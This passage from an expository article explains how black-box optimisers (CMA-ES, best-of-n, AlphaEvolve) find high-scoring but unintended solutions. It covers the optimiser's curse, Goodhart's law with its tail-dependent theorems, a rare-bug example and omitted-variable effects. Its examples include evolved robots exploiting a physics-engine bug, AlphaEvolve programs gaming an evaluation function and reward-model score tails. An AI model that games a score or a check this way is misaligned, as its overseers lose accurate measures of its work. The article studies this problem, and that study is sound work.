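# Black-box optimisers and high-scoring but unintended solutions

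## What information a black-box optimiser uses

Black-box optimisation is the search for good solutions when nobody has a formula that connects a solution to its quality. Judging a solution may require running a simulation, reading a sensor or carrying out an experiment. Zim and Holeňa (2026), in *Artificial Neural Networks as Surrogate Models in Black Box Optimization*, define the field by the restriction that the algorithm can only submit candidates and observe the value returned for each. A *black-box optimiser* is a search procedure that proposes candidates, receives a score for each, and uses no other information about them. The score usually stands in for something that people want and cannot measure directly, so a candidate can score highly without having much of it.

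Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved soft robots in a physics simulator. Each robot was made of small cubes, some of which swelled and shrank like muscle, and its score was the distance its centre of mass had moved after ten cycles of swelling and shrinking. The researchers wanted robots that walk, but *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes some that moved in a different way. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cubes. Evolution produced robots with only a few cubes, and their time steps were so long that the lowest cubes could sink into the ground before the program registered a collision. The physics engine then pushed the cubes back up to correct their position, which gave the robots free energy. They vibrated and drifted swiftly across the ground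 until the researchers raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed the time-step calculation.

The search itself had worked correctly, since the bodies it favoured did have high scores. To say what went wrong takes some notation:

- The *candidate space* X is the set of everything the search could propose. For the robots, it is every arrangement of cubes that fits in the grid.
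- The *score* U(x), also called the proxy objective, is the number that the optimiser maximises, as the evaluating program actually computes it. The time-step shortcut is part of U, although nobody thought of it as part of the goal.
- The *true value* V(x) is how good the candidate is by the standard the designers care about. The optimiser never observes it.
- The *error* E(x) is the difference, E = U − V, so that U = V + E.

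An *exploit* is a candidate whose high score comes from a fault or omission in the score rather than from true value. Suppose a galloping body covers 3.0 body lengths in the simulator and would cover 2.9 under correct physics, while a vibrating body covers 3.5 in the simulator but would shake in place without advancing under correct physics. The simulator's error is 0.1 body lengths for the galloping body and 3.5 for the vibrating one. The search ranks the vibrating body higher because it has access only to the simulated distances, not to the true distances or the errors.

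### Three search loops

*The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) gives an outline that fits most randomised searches: keep a probability distribution over candidates, draw a batch from it, evaluate the batch, use the results to update the distribution, and repeat.

The simplest search, *best-of-n*, leaves out the update. It draws n candidates from a fixed distribution, computes U for each and returns the one with the highest score. People use it, for example, to pick one of many answers that a language model has generated. The fixed distribution is called the *base distribution*, written p, and is the one candidates would come from if the score played no part. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) defines a version that picks at random among candidates tied for the highest score.

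An evolution strategy updates the distribution from which it draws candidates. The best-known one for continuous problems is the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES. Each candidate is a list of real numbers drawn from a multivariate normal, a bell-shaped distribution with a centre m, an overall width σ and a shape C. One generation goes as follows.

1. Draw λ candidates, each from m + σ·N(0, C).
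2. Compute their scores and sort them from best to worst.
3. Move the centre to a weighted average of the best μ candidates, with the larger weights on the higher ranks.
4. Adjust σ and C, so that the cloud comes to match the contour lines of the score and later samples fall in more promising directions.

Hansen suggests keeping about half of the candidates (μ ≈ λ/2) and, as a simple choice, giving them weights that decrease linearly with rank. With ten candidates and five survivors, the weights are 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15. After some generations, the candidates may be far from where the search began.

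Program search with a language model keeps the cycle of proposal and selection, but the language model replaces the normal distribution as the source of proposals. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes how mathematicians worked with AlphaEvolve, a system of this kind from Google DeepMind. The user supplies a problem statement in ordinary language, an initial program (typically a naive solution) and an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. A language model reads the program and proposes an edit. The system runs the evaluation function, which it cannot modify, on the edited program and uses the scores to guide which programs later edits build on. A run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs.

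AlphaEvolve is only partly a black box, because the language model that proposes edits has read the problem statement. This presumably makes sensible edits more likely. The statement has no influence on how programs are ranked, so a program that ignores its plain meaning and scores 10 still outranks one that respects it and scores 9. Bäuerle and colleagues report programs that raised their score by returning a type of data the evaluation function did not expect.

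### Ranks, ties and intentions

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, which carries less information than their scores. Step 2 sorts the candidates by score and keeps only their order. The best of ten candidates gets a weight of one third whether its score was slightly better than the others or better by a factor of a million.

Some optimisers produce the same candidates whether they maximise a score U or g(U), where g is any strictly increasing function. Auger and Hansen prove this in *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) for a class of methods that includes simplified forms of CMA-ES. Suppose two runs, one maximising U and the other g(U), start from the same state and use the same random numbers. Both draw the same first batch and, because g preserves order, rank it the same way. The update takes only the ranking and the random numbers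 as inputs, so both runs reach the same new state and draw the same second batch, and so on for every later batch. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy for Low Effective Dimensionality* (2024) lists the same property for the full CMA-ES algorithm. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) treats it as a design principle that optimising a function or its cube should make no difference. Best-of-n also has the property, since the candidate with the highest U also has the highest g(U).

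Auger and Hansen count this as a strength, with some reason, because an error in the score does harm only if it changes the outcome of a comparison. Wahi gives the clearest example, in which the score equals the true value plus a constant. The error is the same for every candidate, so however large it is, the ranking is perfect and more selection never hurts. The size of the error E depends on the units of U, which a rank-based search ignores, so size alone does not show how dangerous the error is. E does harm when it varies enough between candidates to put a worse one above a better one.

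Sorting candidates by score also discards information that could reveal a bug. If a bug inflates one candidate's score to a trillion, an engineer who looked at the number would suspect a bug, but the optimiser uses only the fact that the candidate ranked first.

Ties lose a different kind of information. Cheney and colleagues sorted their evolved robots by gait and found, among others, inchworms that arch and stretch, upright jumpers, and long bodies that bounce their hindquarters. If an inchworm and a bouncer travel the same distance, they get the same score, so the search has no basis for choosing between them. Auger and Hansen's algorithms break such a tie by the order in which the candidates were drawn. A designer might care a great deal which one the search returns, for instance because only one would survive being built in rubber, but that preference is part of V, not of the score.

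Some optimisers use the size of the scores. One is the Hessian estimation evolution strategy, a relative of CMA-ES. *Convergence Analysis of the Hessian Estimation Evolution Strategy* (2020) shows that it behaves identically only under changes of the form aU + b with a positive, so cubing the score would alter its path. Using the values gives it more information about U, but finer measurements of the simulated distance contain no information about whether the simulation is right.

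Engineers' intentions can affect a black-box optimiser's search only through the score and whatever else they set up beforehand. If two engineers run the same search on the same robot simulator with the same random seed, they get the same robot body, even if one wants a robot that walks and the other wants to find bugs in the simulator. A body that scores well by vibrating in a way that exploits a bug would be a failure for the first engineer and a success for the second.

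### What enters besides the score

Besides scores, a black-box optimiser uses considerable information from three sources: how the search encodes candidates, where it starts, and how it makes new candidates from old ones. Hansen remarks in a footnote that knowledge about the problem may well enter through the encoding and how people compose the score.

The soft robots show how much an encoding can matter. Cheney and colleagues compared two encodings, scoring robots only on distance travelled. They ran the search 35 times with each encoding, using 30 robots per generation for 1,000 generations. The direct encoding used 5,000 numbers per robot, five for each cell of a 10 × 10 × 10 grid. One number determined whether the cell held a cube, and the other four determined its material. In the other encoding, the search evolved a small network of sines, Gaussians and similar functions that takes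 a cell's coordinates and returns its contents. Such a network tends to produce symmetry and repetition, so its robots had large connected patches of one material, and a patch of muscle that contracts all at once can push a body along. These robots moved far better than the directly encoded ones, which looked like random mixtures of materials and hardly improved over the whole run. However, the two treatments also used different evolutionary algorithms, and Cheney and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the algorithm used with the networks, which starts with simple networks and adds complexity over time.

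The search depends on its starting point as well as on the ranking of candidates. Replacing U with any increasing function of U preserves the ranking and does not affect the search, but changing the coordinates of the candidate space can. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy for Low Effective Dimensionality* states that CMA-ES is unaffected by invertible linear changes of coordinates if the initial state changes to match. A user who rescales the variables but keeps the same initial centre and width gets a different search.

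AlphaEvolve's users saw a similar effect when working on the kissing number problem, which is to fit as many non-overlapping unit spheres as possible around a central unit sphere. Experts at Google DeepMind found that, for the same mathematical goal, the system did better when it evolved a time-limited search program, changing the initial points and the search function together, than when they asked it for the arrangement of points directly.

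The *mutation operator* produces new candidates from old ones. CMA-ES adds random noise of a learned shape, and AlphaEvolve uses a language model to edit them. Random changes to the characters of a Python file would nearly always produce something that does not run. A language model's edits mostly produce the kind of programs people write, which makes the search practical but also means that it reaches some programs easily and others hardly ever.

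Together these choices determine the base distribution p. Two searches with the same U but different p can return different results, and an exploit that is common under one encoding may be very rare or impossible to express under another.

### Optimising power and distance from the base distribution

*Selection pressure* is how strongly a search favours high scores. In best-of-n it is natural to measure it by n. A more general treatment needs a definition that does not depend on the details of any loop, and Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, supply one, which they use to study when a nearly correct score leads to very bad outcomes. For them an optimiser is a rule that takes three inputs, a power k ≥ 0, a score U and a base distribution p, and returns a new distribution over candidates. It has to satisfy four conditions:

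1. At k = 0 the distribution is p, unchanged.
2. The expected score never falls as k grows.
3. As k goes to infinity, the probability of a score above M goes to 1, for every M below the highest attainable score.
4. As k goes to infinity, the expected score approaches the highest attainable score.

If the score has an upper and a lower limit, the last two conditions are equivalent. If scores are unlimited, a rule can satisfy one without the other. It could leave almost all the probability on low-scoring candidates and put a shrinking share on candidates with ever higher scores, which satisfies condition 4 but not condition 3. It could also satisfy condition 3 but not condition 4, by putting nearly all the probability on high-scoring candidates and a small share on ever worse ones that lower the average. V is not one of the three inputs and does not appear in any of the conditions.

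The standard example is the *Boltzmann optimiser*. On a finite candidate space it gives each candidate a probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(k·U(x)).

Increasing k by 1 multiplies the odds of x against y by exp(U(x) − U(y)). If an exploit has a base probability of 1 in 10,000 and scores one point more than everything else, and everything else scores the same, the optimiser returns the exploit about 1.5% of the time at k = 5, about 69% at k = 10, and practically always at k = 20. Unlike best-of-n, this optimiser is affected by the size of the scores, so doubling U has the same effect as doubling k. Best-of-n also fits the definition on a finite space, with n equal to 1 plus k rounded down, but the same k then means a quite different amount of selection.

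To compare methods one needs a common measure, and the usual one is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). If a search returns candidates with distribution q, then

KL(q‖p) = the sum over all x of q(x) · log(q(x)/p(x)).

Let p be the base distribution over candidates and q the distribution of candidates the search returns. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p is the average, over the candidates returned, of the logarithm of how much more likely the search has made them. It is zero when q and p are the same, and is measured in nats with natural logarithms or bits with base 2. If a search draws only from a class of candidates with total base probability ε and keeps their relative frequencies unchanged, the divergence is log(1/ε). Always returning an exploit with a base probability of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires a divergence of log 10,000, or about 9.2 nats.

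For best-of-n there is a simple bound, which Wahi takes from work by Beirami and colleagues:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from describing each candidate by its quantile u, the fraction of the base distribution that scores below it. If ties never occur, u is uniform between 0 and 1 under p, and the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is then the average of log n + (n − 1)·log u under that density. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Ties can only make it smaller. The scores themselves drop out of the calculation because the method uses only ranks.

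| n | Bound in nats | Bound in bits | Chance that the n draws include a 1-in-10,000 exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.02 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 18.49 | over 99.99% |

The bound grows slowly, by only about 7 nats from a thousand draws to a million. But the last column matters more to a designer, because if the exploit outscores everything else, best-of-n returns it whenever it is in the sample. Best-of-n cannot make any candidate more than n times as likely as it was under p, which is a real limit when n is 10 but hardly any limit when n is a million.

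CMA-ES and AlphaEvolve are not bound by this limit, because each round of sampling builds on what the last round selected. With a single variable, a standard normal base distribution and the score U(x) = x, the best of 1,000 independent draws lies on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000,000 about 4.9. An evolution strategy that starts from the same distribution moves its centre upward every generation and widens its steps, so with 1,000 evaluations it can end far beyond the best of a million independent draws. The number of candidates compared is therefore a poor way to compare selection pressure between methods, though it is a fair measure within one method.

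Wahi points out that KL divergence measures how far the distribution of returned candidates is from the base distribution p, but not in which direction it has moved. Two searches can both be 6 nats from p, one with most of its probability on robots that gallop and the other on robots that vibrate through the floor.

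## Why the highest score tends to carry a large error

Picking the candidate with the highest score favours candidates whose errors are positive. Suppose three robot bodies are equally good, and a simulator scores each with a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative. The score of the body that ranks first is probably too high. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. The paper shows that the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average.

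### The optimiser's curse

In their illustration, an analyst estimates the values of three options, each with a true value of 0. The estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages 0, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. An analyst who picks the option with the highest estimate still gets a value of 0, so the average disappointment is 0.85. With 30 options it is about 2, according to a textbook passage that *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes.

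The general proof is short. Hold the true values of the candidates fixed and let each score have an error with mean zero.

1. The highest score is at least as high as the score of the truly best candidate. That candidate's score equals its true value on average, so the average highest score is at least the highest true value.
2. The true value of the candidate that ranks first is at most the highest true value.

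On average, the chosen candidate's score is therefore at least as high as its true value. The two averages are equal only if a truly best candidate always ranks first. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality and relates it to overfitting, in which a model fits its training data better than it fits new data.

The effect is smaller when the candidates' true values differ more, because errors then change the winner less often. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When neighbouring options are one error standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. When they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation.

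Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, discuss this bias in online experiments, where a company uses the same data to choose a product change and measure its benefit. They note that the bias grows with the noise in the data and with the threshold a change must pass, and that it is smaller for changes with larger true effects.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast, not a bad decision. Picking the highest estimate does at least as well on average as any other choice if the errors are independent and equally spread and nothing else distinguishes the options.

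### How much of a high score is error

When V and E are independent and normal with mean zero, there is an exact formula for how much of a high score is true value. Look for a number k such that V − kU is uncorrelated with U. The covariance of V − kU with U is

var(V) − k·(var(V) + var(E)),

which is zero when k = var(V)/(var(V) + var(E)). For jointly normal variables, zero correlation implies independence, so the average of V − kU is zero whatever U is. Therefore

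E[V | U = u] = u · var(V)/(var(V) + var(E)).

Suppose the true value V has variance 1 and a candidate scores 4. If the error E has variance 0.25, the candidate's expected true value is 3.2. If E has variance 1, the expected true value is 2, so half the score is expected to be error. If E has variance 4, the expected true value is 0.8.

Unbiased scores can still be predictably too high. The scores are unbiased for a given true value, so if many candidates have V = 2, their scores average 2. But a searcher knows a candidate's score and not its true value. Candidates that score 4 include some with V = 4 and no error and some with V = 2 and an error of 2. The second kind are more common, because true values of 4 are rare.

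In this model, more search still helps a designer who cares only about V, even though the error of the chosen candidate also grows. With var(V) = var(E) = 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an average score of about 4.6, and its true value and error each average about 2.3. For the highest-scoring of a million, the average score is about 6.9, and the true value and error each average about 3.4.

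### Correcting the forecast without changing the choice

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true value before the score is known. With a normal prior centred on m and a normal error, the corrected estimate is

m + b·(u − m), with b = var(V)/(var(V) + var(E)).

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls each score towards the prior mean. With m = 0, it is the formula derived above. It removes the disappointment if the prior is right. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* simulates 10,000 experiments and compares the raw estimates with shrunken ones whose prior matches the distribution that generated the true effects. On average, among the experiments that passed the selection threshold, the raw estimates were too high and the shrunken ones were right, whatever the threshold.

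But if all candidates have the same prior and the same error variance, shrinkage cannot change which one comes first. Both m and b are then the same for every candidate, so the corrected estimate is an increasing function of the score, and best-of-n and CMA-ES make the same selections with either. An engineer who shrinks the scores ends up with the same winning robot, but gets a better forecast of how well it will walk.

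Shrinkage can change which action is chosen if some scores are noisier than others. The Arbital article *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Choosing the highest estimate selects one of the bad actions about 90% of the time, since the highest of the five noisy estimates averages about $96. If the analyst instead starts from a prior with mean $0 and standard deviation $20, an estimate of $96 for a noisy action shrinks to about $3.70, while an estimate of $12 for a precise action shrinks only to about $11.90. After this correction, the analyst chooses a bad action well under 1% of the time.

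*SAGE* (2026) applies the same method to real comparisons from a search for better language-model prompts. Each of the search's eight cycles tested new prompts against the current one and kept a winner. Multiplying the winners' measured gains gave a total improvement of 29.4%, which the paper treats as too optimistic. It therefore fits one prior to all 19 candidate prompts, including the losers, and shrinks the noisier measurements more.

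A black-box optimiser cannot make this correction from scores alone, because it needs an error variance for each candidate. Repeated evaluation can supply one if the error is random noise. If the error comes from a fault in a deterministic simulator, every repetition returns the same wrong score, so the estimated variance is zero. A wrong prior is also a problem. Mudd and colleagues warn that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to the choice of prior when the data have been selected. Arbital's article goes further, claiming that a search over a wide enough space will tend to find candidates for which the prior or the variance estimate is badly wrong.

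### When more search stops helping

In the normal model, the expected true value rises for as long as the search continues. Whether this holds for other errors depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Consider all candidates that score at least t. Keeping the top 1/n of candidates is roughly as selective as taking the best of n. A candidate with true value v passes the threshold if its error is at least t − v. If V and E are independent, the distribution of true values among the candidates that pass is therefore proportional to

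p_V(v) · P(E ≥ t − v),

where p_V is the density of V before selection. The second factor shows how much a higher true value improves a candidate's chance of passing. The table compares a candidate with V = 1 to one with V = 0 for three distributions of the error.

| Distribution of the error | Ratio of their chances of passing, t = 10 | Ratio at t = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | about 15,000 | about 10⁴³ |
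| Exponential with mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, P(E > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1 | 1.37 | 1.03 |

If errors are normally distributed, true value (V) matters more as the score threshold rises, because an error of 10 is much rarer than an error of 9. If errors follow a power law, an error of 100 is nearly as common as an error of 99, so a candidate with V = 1 is barely more likely to reach a score of 100 than one with V = 0.

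*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) turns this into two theorems, both of which assume that V and E are independent. Most of the paper concerns penalties on KL divergence. Its title refers to *Goodhart's law*, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

Their Theorem 6 covers light-tailed errors. It requires that P(E > t + 1)/P(E > t) goes to 0 as t grows, which is true of normal errors. If V also has a finite mean and no upper limit, then E[V | U > t], the average true value among options scoring above t, goes to infinity as t grows. Strong enough selection can therefore raise the average true value to any level, however large the error's variance.

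Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors and has three conditions:

- V has a finite mean.
- E is *subexponential*. This means that, for large x, the sum of two independent errors exceeds x about twice as often as a single error does. A very large sum then nearly always comes from one very large error and not from two moderate ones. Power laws and lognormal distributions have this property.
- The tail of V is enough lighter than the tail of E that tᵖ·P(V > t)/P(E > t) goes to 0 for some p > 1.

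Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ t] goes to E[V], the average of the base distribution. The selected candidates have enormous scores but are on average no better or worse than candidates picked at random, so on this result alone the designers have wasted only the effort of the search.

Exponential errors don't meet the conditions of either theorem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out the case where V is uniform between 0 and 1. If the error has a mean of 0.1, stricter selection raises the average true value of the remaining candidates until only the top 10% are left. The average then stays at 0.90 under any stricter selection, and U and V are uncorrelated among the remaining candidates.

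In another example from the same paper, V is still uniform between 0 and 1, but the error has a power-law density proportional to x^(−3.5), scaled so that its standard deviation is 1/256 of that of V. As selection increases, the average true value rises and then drops sharply, back to 0.5. Over part of this range, U and V are negatively correlated among the selected candidates. This happens because a candidate with a low V needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and under a power law the average amount by which an error exceeds a required minimum is proportional to that minimum. Among candidates that score at least 10, those with V = 0 have an average score of about 16.7, while those with V = 1 average 16.0.

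Heavy-tailed errors do no harm if the true value V has a still heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in that case, if both follow power laws, the correlation between the score U and V among the selected candidates approaches 1, so an extreme score nearly always comes from an extreme true value.

They also warn designers who know the correlation ρ between U and V before selection that keeping less than roughly a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates may be counterproductive. For ρ = 0.99 this threshold is 14%, and safely keeping only the top 1% would require ρ = 0.99995. But the threshold fits some distributions much better than others. With normal errors and ρ = 0.995, the correlation among selected candidates stays substantial until the fraction falls to around 10⁻²². In a case where V and the error E both follow power laws and E has the heavier tail, harm begins at a fraction thousands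 of times smaller than the threshold.

### Errors that depend on true value

Both of Kwa and colleagues' theorems assume that a candidate's error is independent of its true value. This assumption often fails in practice, for instance when a candidate raises its score by using up something the score leaves out. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption and distinguishes four regimes by what happens as the threshold on the score rises.

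| Regime | What happens to the selected candidates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | U and V stay positively correlated, and average V goes to its maximum | V has a heavier power-law tail than E |
| Benign | The correlation goes to 0, but average V still goes to its maximum | V and E are independent and normal |
| Weak | Average V stays below some level short of its maximum | V is uniform and E is exponential |
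| Strong | Average V goes to its minimum | V is exponential, and large errors occur mostly where V is small |

The names vary between papers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a case strong if U and V become negatively correlated among the selected candidates, even if the average true value only falls back to its starting level.

When V and E are jointly normal with covariance c, the earlier derivation still works with an extra term:

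E[V | U = u] = u · (var(V) + c)/(var(V) + var(E) + 2c).

Majka and El-Mhamdi find the same coefficient for candidates above a high threshold. They assume that var(V) is greater than var(E) and conclude that average true value always goes to infinity, whatever the covariance c. The conclusion holds for every covariance only because of this assumption. A covariance can never be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations, so if V has the larger variance, c must be above −var(V) and the coefficient's numerator is positive.

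If the error has a larger variance than the true value, c can fall below −var(V), and the coefficient becomes negative. For example, if var(V) = 1, var(E) = 4 and c = −1.5, the coefficient is (1 − 1.5)/(1 + 4 − 3) = −0.25, so a score of 4 implies an expected true value of −1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an average true value of about −1.15, and the highest-scoring of a million about −1.7. Each extra point of true value lowers the error by 1.5 points on average and so lowers the score by half a point. A robot score might behave this way if it included a penalty for energy use that took more points from good walkers than they gained by walking further.

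This failure is easier to notice than the others because U and V are negatively correlated even before any selection, at −0.35 in the example. An engineer who judged a few dozen random candidates by hand would have a good chance of seeing that correlation.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong regime has no such problem with its variances. The true value V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and they build the error E so that it has a power-law tail and is large where V is close to 0. Selecting for a high score therefore selects for a low true value. In one version, P(E > x) = 1/x² for x above 1, and candidates that score above 20 have an average true value of about 0.0025. An error with a lighter tail makes the outcome worse here, because an error of the same size then occurs at an even smaller V.

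Unbiased error does not prevent this problem either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but its tail is heavier where the true value is lower. The average true value of the selected candidates falls without limit. Kwa and colleagues give a milder example with light tails. V is standard normal, and the error is zero except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with variance 4. They state that E[V | U ≥ t] goes to 0, but the limit is 1, because among the noisy candidates those with V near 1 need the smallest errors to reach t. The example still shows that light tails and zero average error do not guarantee unlimited improvement. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and true value also explains why true value has fallen in experiments that optimised learned scores, even though such scores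 appear to be light-tailed.

### A rare bug

A bug in the evaluating program can make the selected candidate's true value rise and then fall as the search tries more candidates, even without heavy tails. Suppose that nearly all candidates have standard normal scores that exactly equal their true values. One candidate in 100,000 triggers a bug, scores 20 and has a true value of 0. The search selects the highest-scoring of n candidates.

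| n | Chance that the sample contains a bugged candidate | Expected score of the pick | Expected true value of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 14.3 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 20.0 | 0.0 |

The second column is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ. The pick is worth 0 if the sample contains a bugged candidate, so the last column is the chance that the sample contains none, multiplied by the average maximum of n standard normal draws.

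True value peaks because these two factors change at very different rates. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 draws raises the average value of the best honest candidate by about half a point, from 3.9 to 4.4, but it raises the chance of returning a worthless candidate from 9.5% to 63%. The expected true value is highest at a little under 7,000 draws, where that chance is about 6.5%. The expected score keeps rising throughout, so a designer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

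Tests on random candidates would probably not reveal the problem. Before selection, the correlation between U and V is 0.998, and an engineer who inspected 1,000 random candidates would have a 1% chance of seeing a bugged one. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule, selection would stop at the top 6%, or about the best of 16. That is far too early here, since true value keeps rising for several thousand more draws.

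Limit theorems don't help much either. The bug's score is capped at 20 and legitimate scores have no upper limit, so a large enough search would find legitimate candidates that score more than 20, and true value would then rise again, but this would take around 10⁸⁸ draws.

Shrinkage helps only if the engineer's model of the error includes the possibility of a bug. Someone who believes the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1 would shrink a score of 20 to 19.8 and still choose the bugged candidate. Someone who allows for a 1-in-100,000 chance of a bug, with bugged scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, would conclude that any score above about 5.5 is more likely to come from a bug than not. Past that point, the corrected estimate falls as the score rises, so shrinkage changes the ranking even though every candidate has the same prior. The earlier result, that shrinkage does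 not change the choice, depended on normal errors.

A sample of real scores can miss rare errors, just as the engineer's tests can. Kwa and colleagues examined reward models, neural networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. One model's scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model looked approximately normal. Its scores for 30,000 random strings of text were harder to interpret, with one outlier that might point to a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues took the results as evidence of light-tailed errors, but noted that they could not rule out extreme scores among the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. A sample of 30,000 would miss a bug that affects 1 in 100,000 strings about three times in four.

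### Goodhart's law and Goodhart's Curse

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort such failures by their cause. Two of their types can arise from selection alone. In *regressional* Goodhart, the score equals the true value plus noise, and selecting for the score also selects for the noise. The normal model above is their example, and they argue that no inexact measure can avoid the effect. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection moves candidates into a region where the usual relation between score and true value no longer holds. This can happen because people fitted a simple model to ordinary cases, or because the relation itself changes, as when wind exceeds the speed an instrument can measure accurately. The rare bug belongs to the second group, since scores match true values exactly up to the point where the bug takes over. (Their other two types involve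 interventions that change what causes what, and agents with goals of their own.)

These types classify errors by cause, not by severity. Independent noise is regressional whether its tail is light or heavy. With a light tail, more search keeps improving the candidates, but with a heavy tail, more search can eventually undo all the improvement.

*Goodhart's Curse*, a term Arbital's article credits to Yudkowsky, combines Goodhart's law with the optimiser's curse. The argument is that a powerful search for a high score U will tend to find places where U is higher than the true value V, even if U is accurate on average. A more powerful search covers more candidates, so it can find smaller and rarer flaws in the score. This can happen even if the search has no tendency towards bad outcomes, because very high values of U are more likely than ordinary values to involve a large positive error.

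Selecting for a high score tends to favour large errors whenever true value V and error E are independent, because a candidate with a larger error is always at least as likely to pass a threshold. Showing that true value ends up low requires further assumptions. Arbital's article cites Garrabrant's objection that if the score U and V are positively correlated and jointly normal, choosing the highest U is the best way to get a high V. The article concedes that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. Kwa and colleagues' theorems supply conditions for independent errors, but there is no comparably general result for dependent errors or rare bugs.

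Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that under strong optimisation the harmful regime is plausibly the default, because the better outcomes require narrow conditions, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The theorems do not establish the first claim. They show that some errors lead to harm and others do not, but not how often each kind occurs in practice, and the constructions in which true value falls to its minimum are also quite special. The second claim has better support. If the bug in the example affected one candidate in ten million instead of one in 100,000, the best number of draws would be about 440,000 instead of 7,000, and a designer who has never seen the bug cannot tell which rate applies.

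## What happens to variables the score leaves out

A score can measure one thing perfectly and still lead a search to a poor candidate, because raising what it measures may reduce something else that people care about. Suppose a robot design has a speed x₁ and a durability x₂, neither of which can be negative. Both add weight, and a weight limit requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10. The designers care about both, with diminishing returns, so the true value is V = √x₁ + √x₂. The score is speed alone, U = x₁, which the simulator measures without error.

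| Design (x₁, x₂) | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (9, 1) | 9 | 4 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 3.16 |
| (5, 5), the best design | 5 | 4.47 |

A search that starts at (1, 1) can first use spare weight to raise speed to 9, which doubles the true value without reducing durability. At (9, 1) no spare weight is left, so any further increase in speed reduces durability. Raising speed from 9 to 10 increases the score by one point, but the true value falls, because the extra speed adds √10 − 3, or about 0.16, and the lost durability subtracts 1.

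Best-of-n shows the same rise and fall. The table below gives averages for the fastest of n designs drawn uniformly at random from all designs within the weight limit.

| n | Speed | Durability | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.37 |
| 10 | 7.30 | 1.35 | 3.75 |
| 100 | 9.12 | 0.44 | 3.62 |
| 10,000 | 9.91 | 0.04 | 3.34 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.99 | 0.004 | 3.22 |

About ten draws give the best result, and with 10,000 the chosen design is on average worse than one picked at random. The weight limit is enough to cause this, even without a heavy-tailed error or a bug, because the fastest designs have almost no weight left for anything else.

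### How far the true value can fall

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this problem for any number of variables, which they call attributes. Their model rests on the following assumptions.

- A state of the world is a list of L attributes, each with a lowest possible value.
- The true value V is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- The attributes share limited resources. A state is feasible only if its cost C is at most 0, and C is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
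- The score depends on fewer than L of the attributes. It is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes.
- The optimiser moves the state along a continuous path through feasible states, and the score approaches its highest attainable value. The path can otherwise take any course.

The first theorem in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" is that if the optimiser's path settles at some state, every attribute missing from the score has its lowest possible value there. The proof is by contradiction. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly without affecting the score and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the score, so the state could not have had the highest score.

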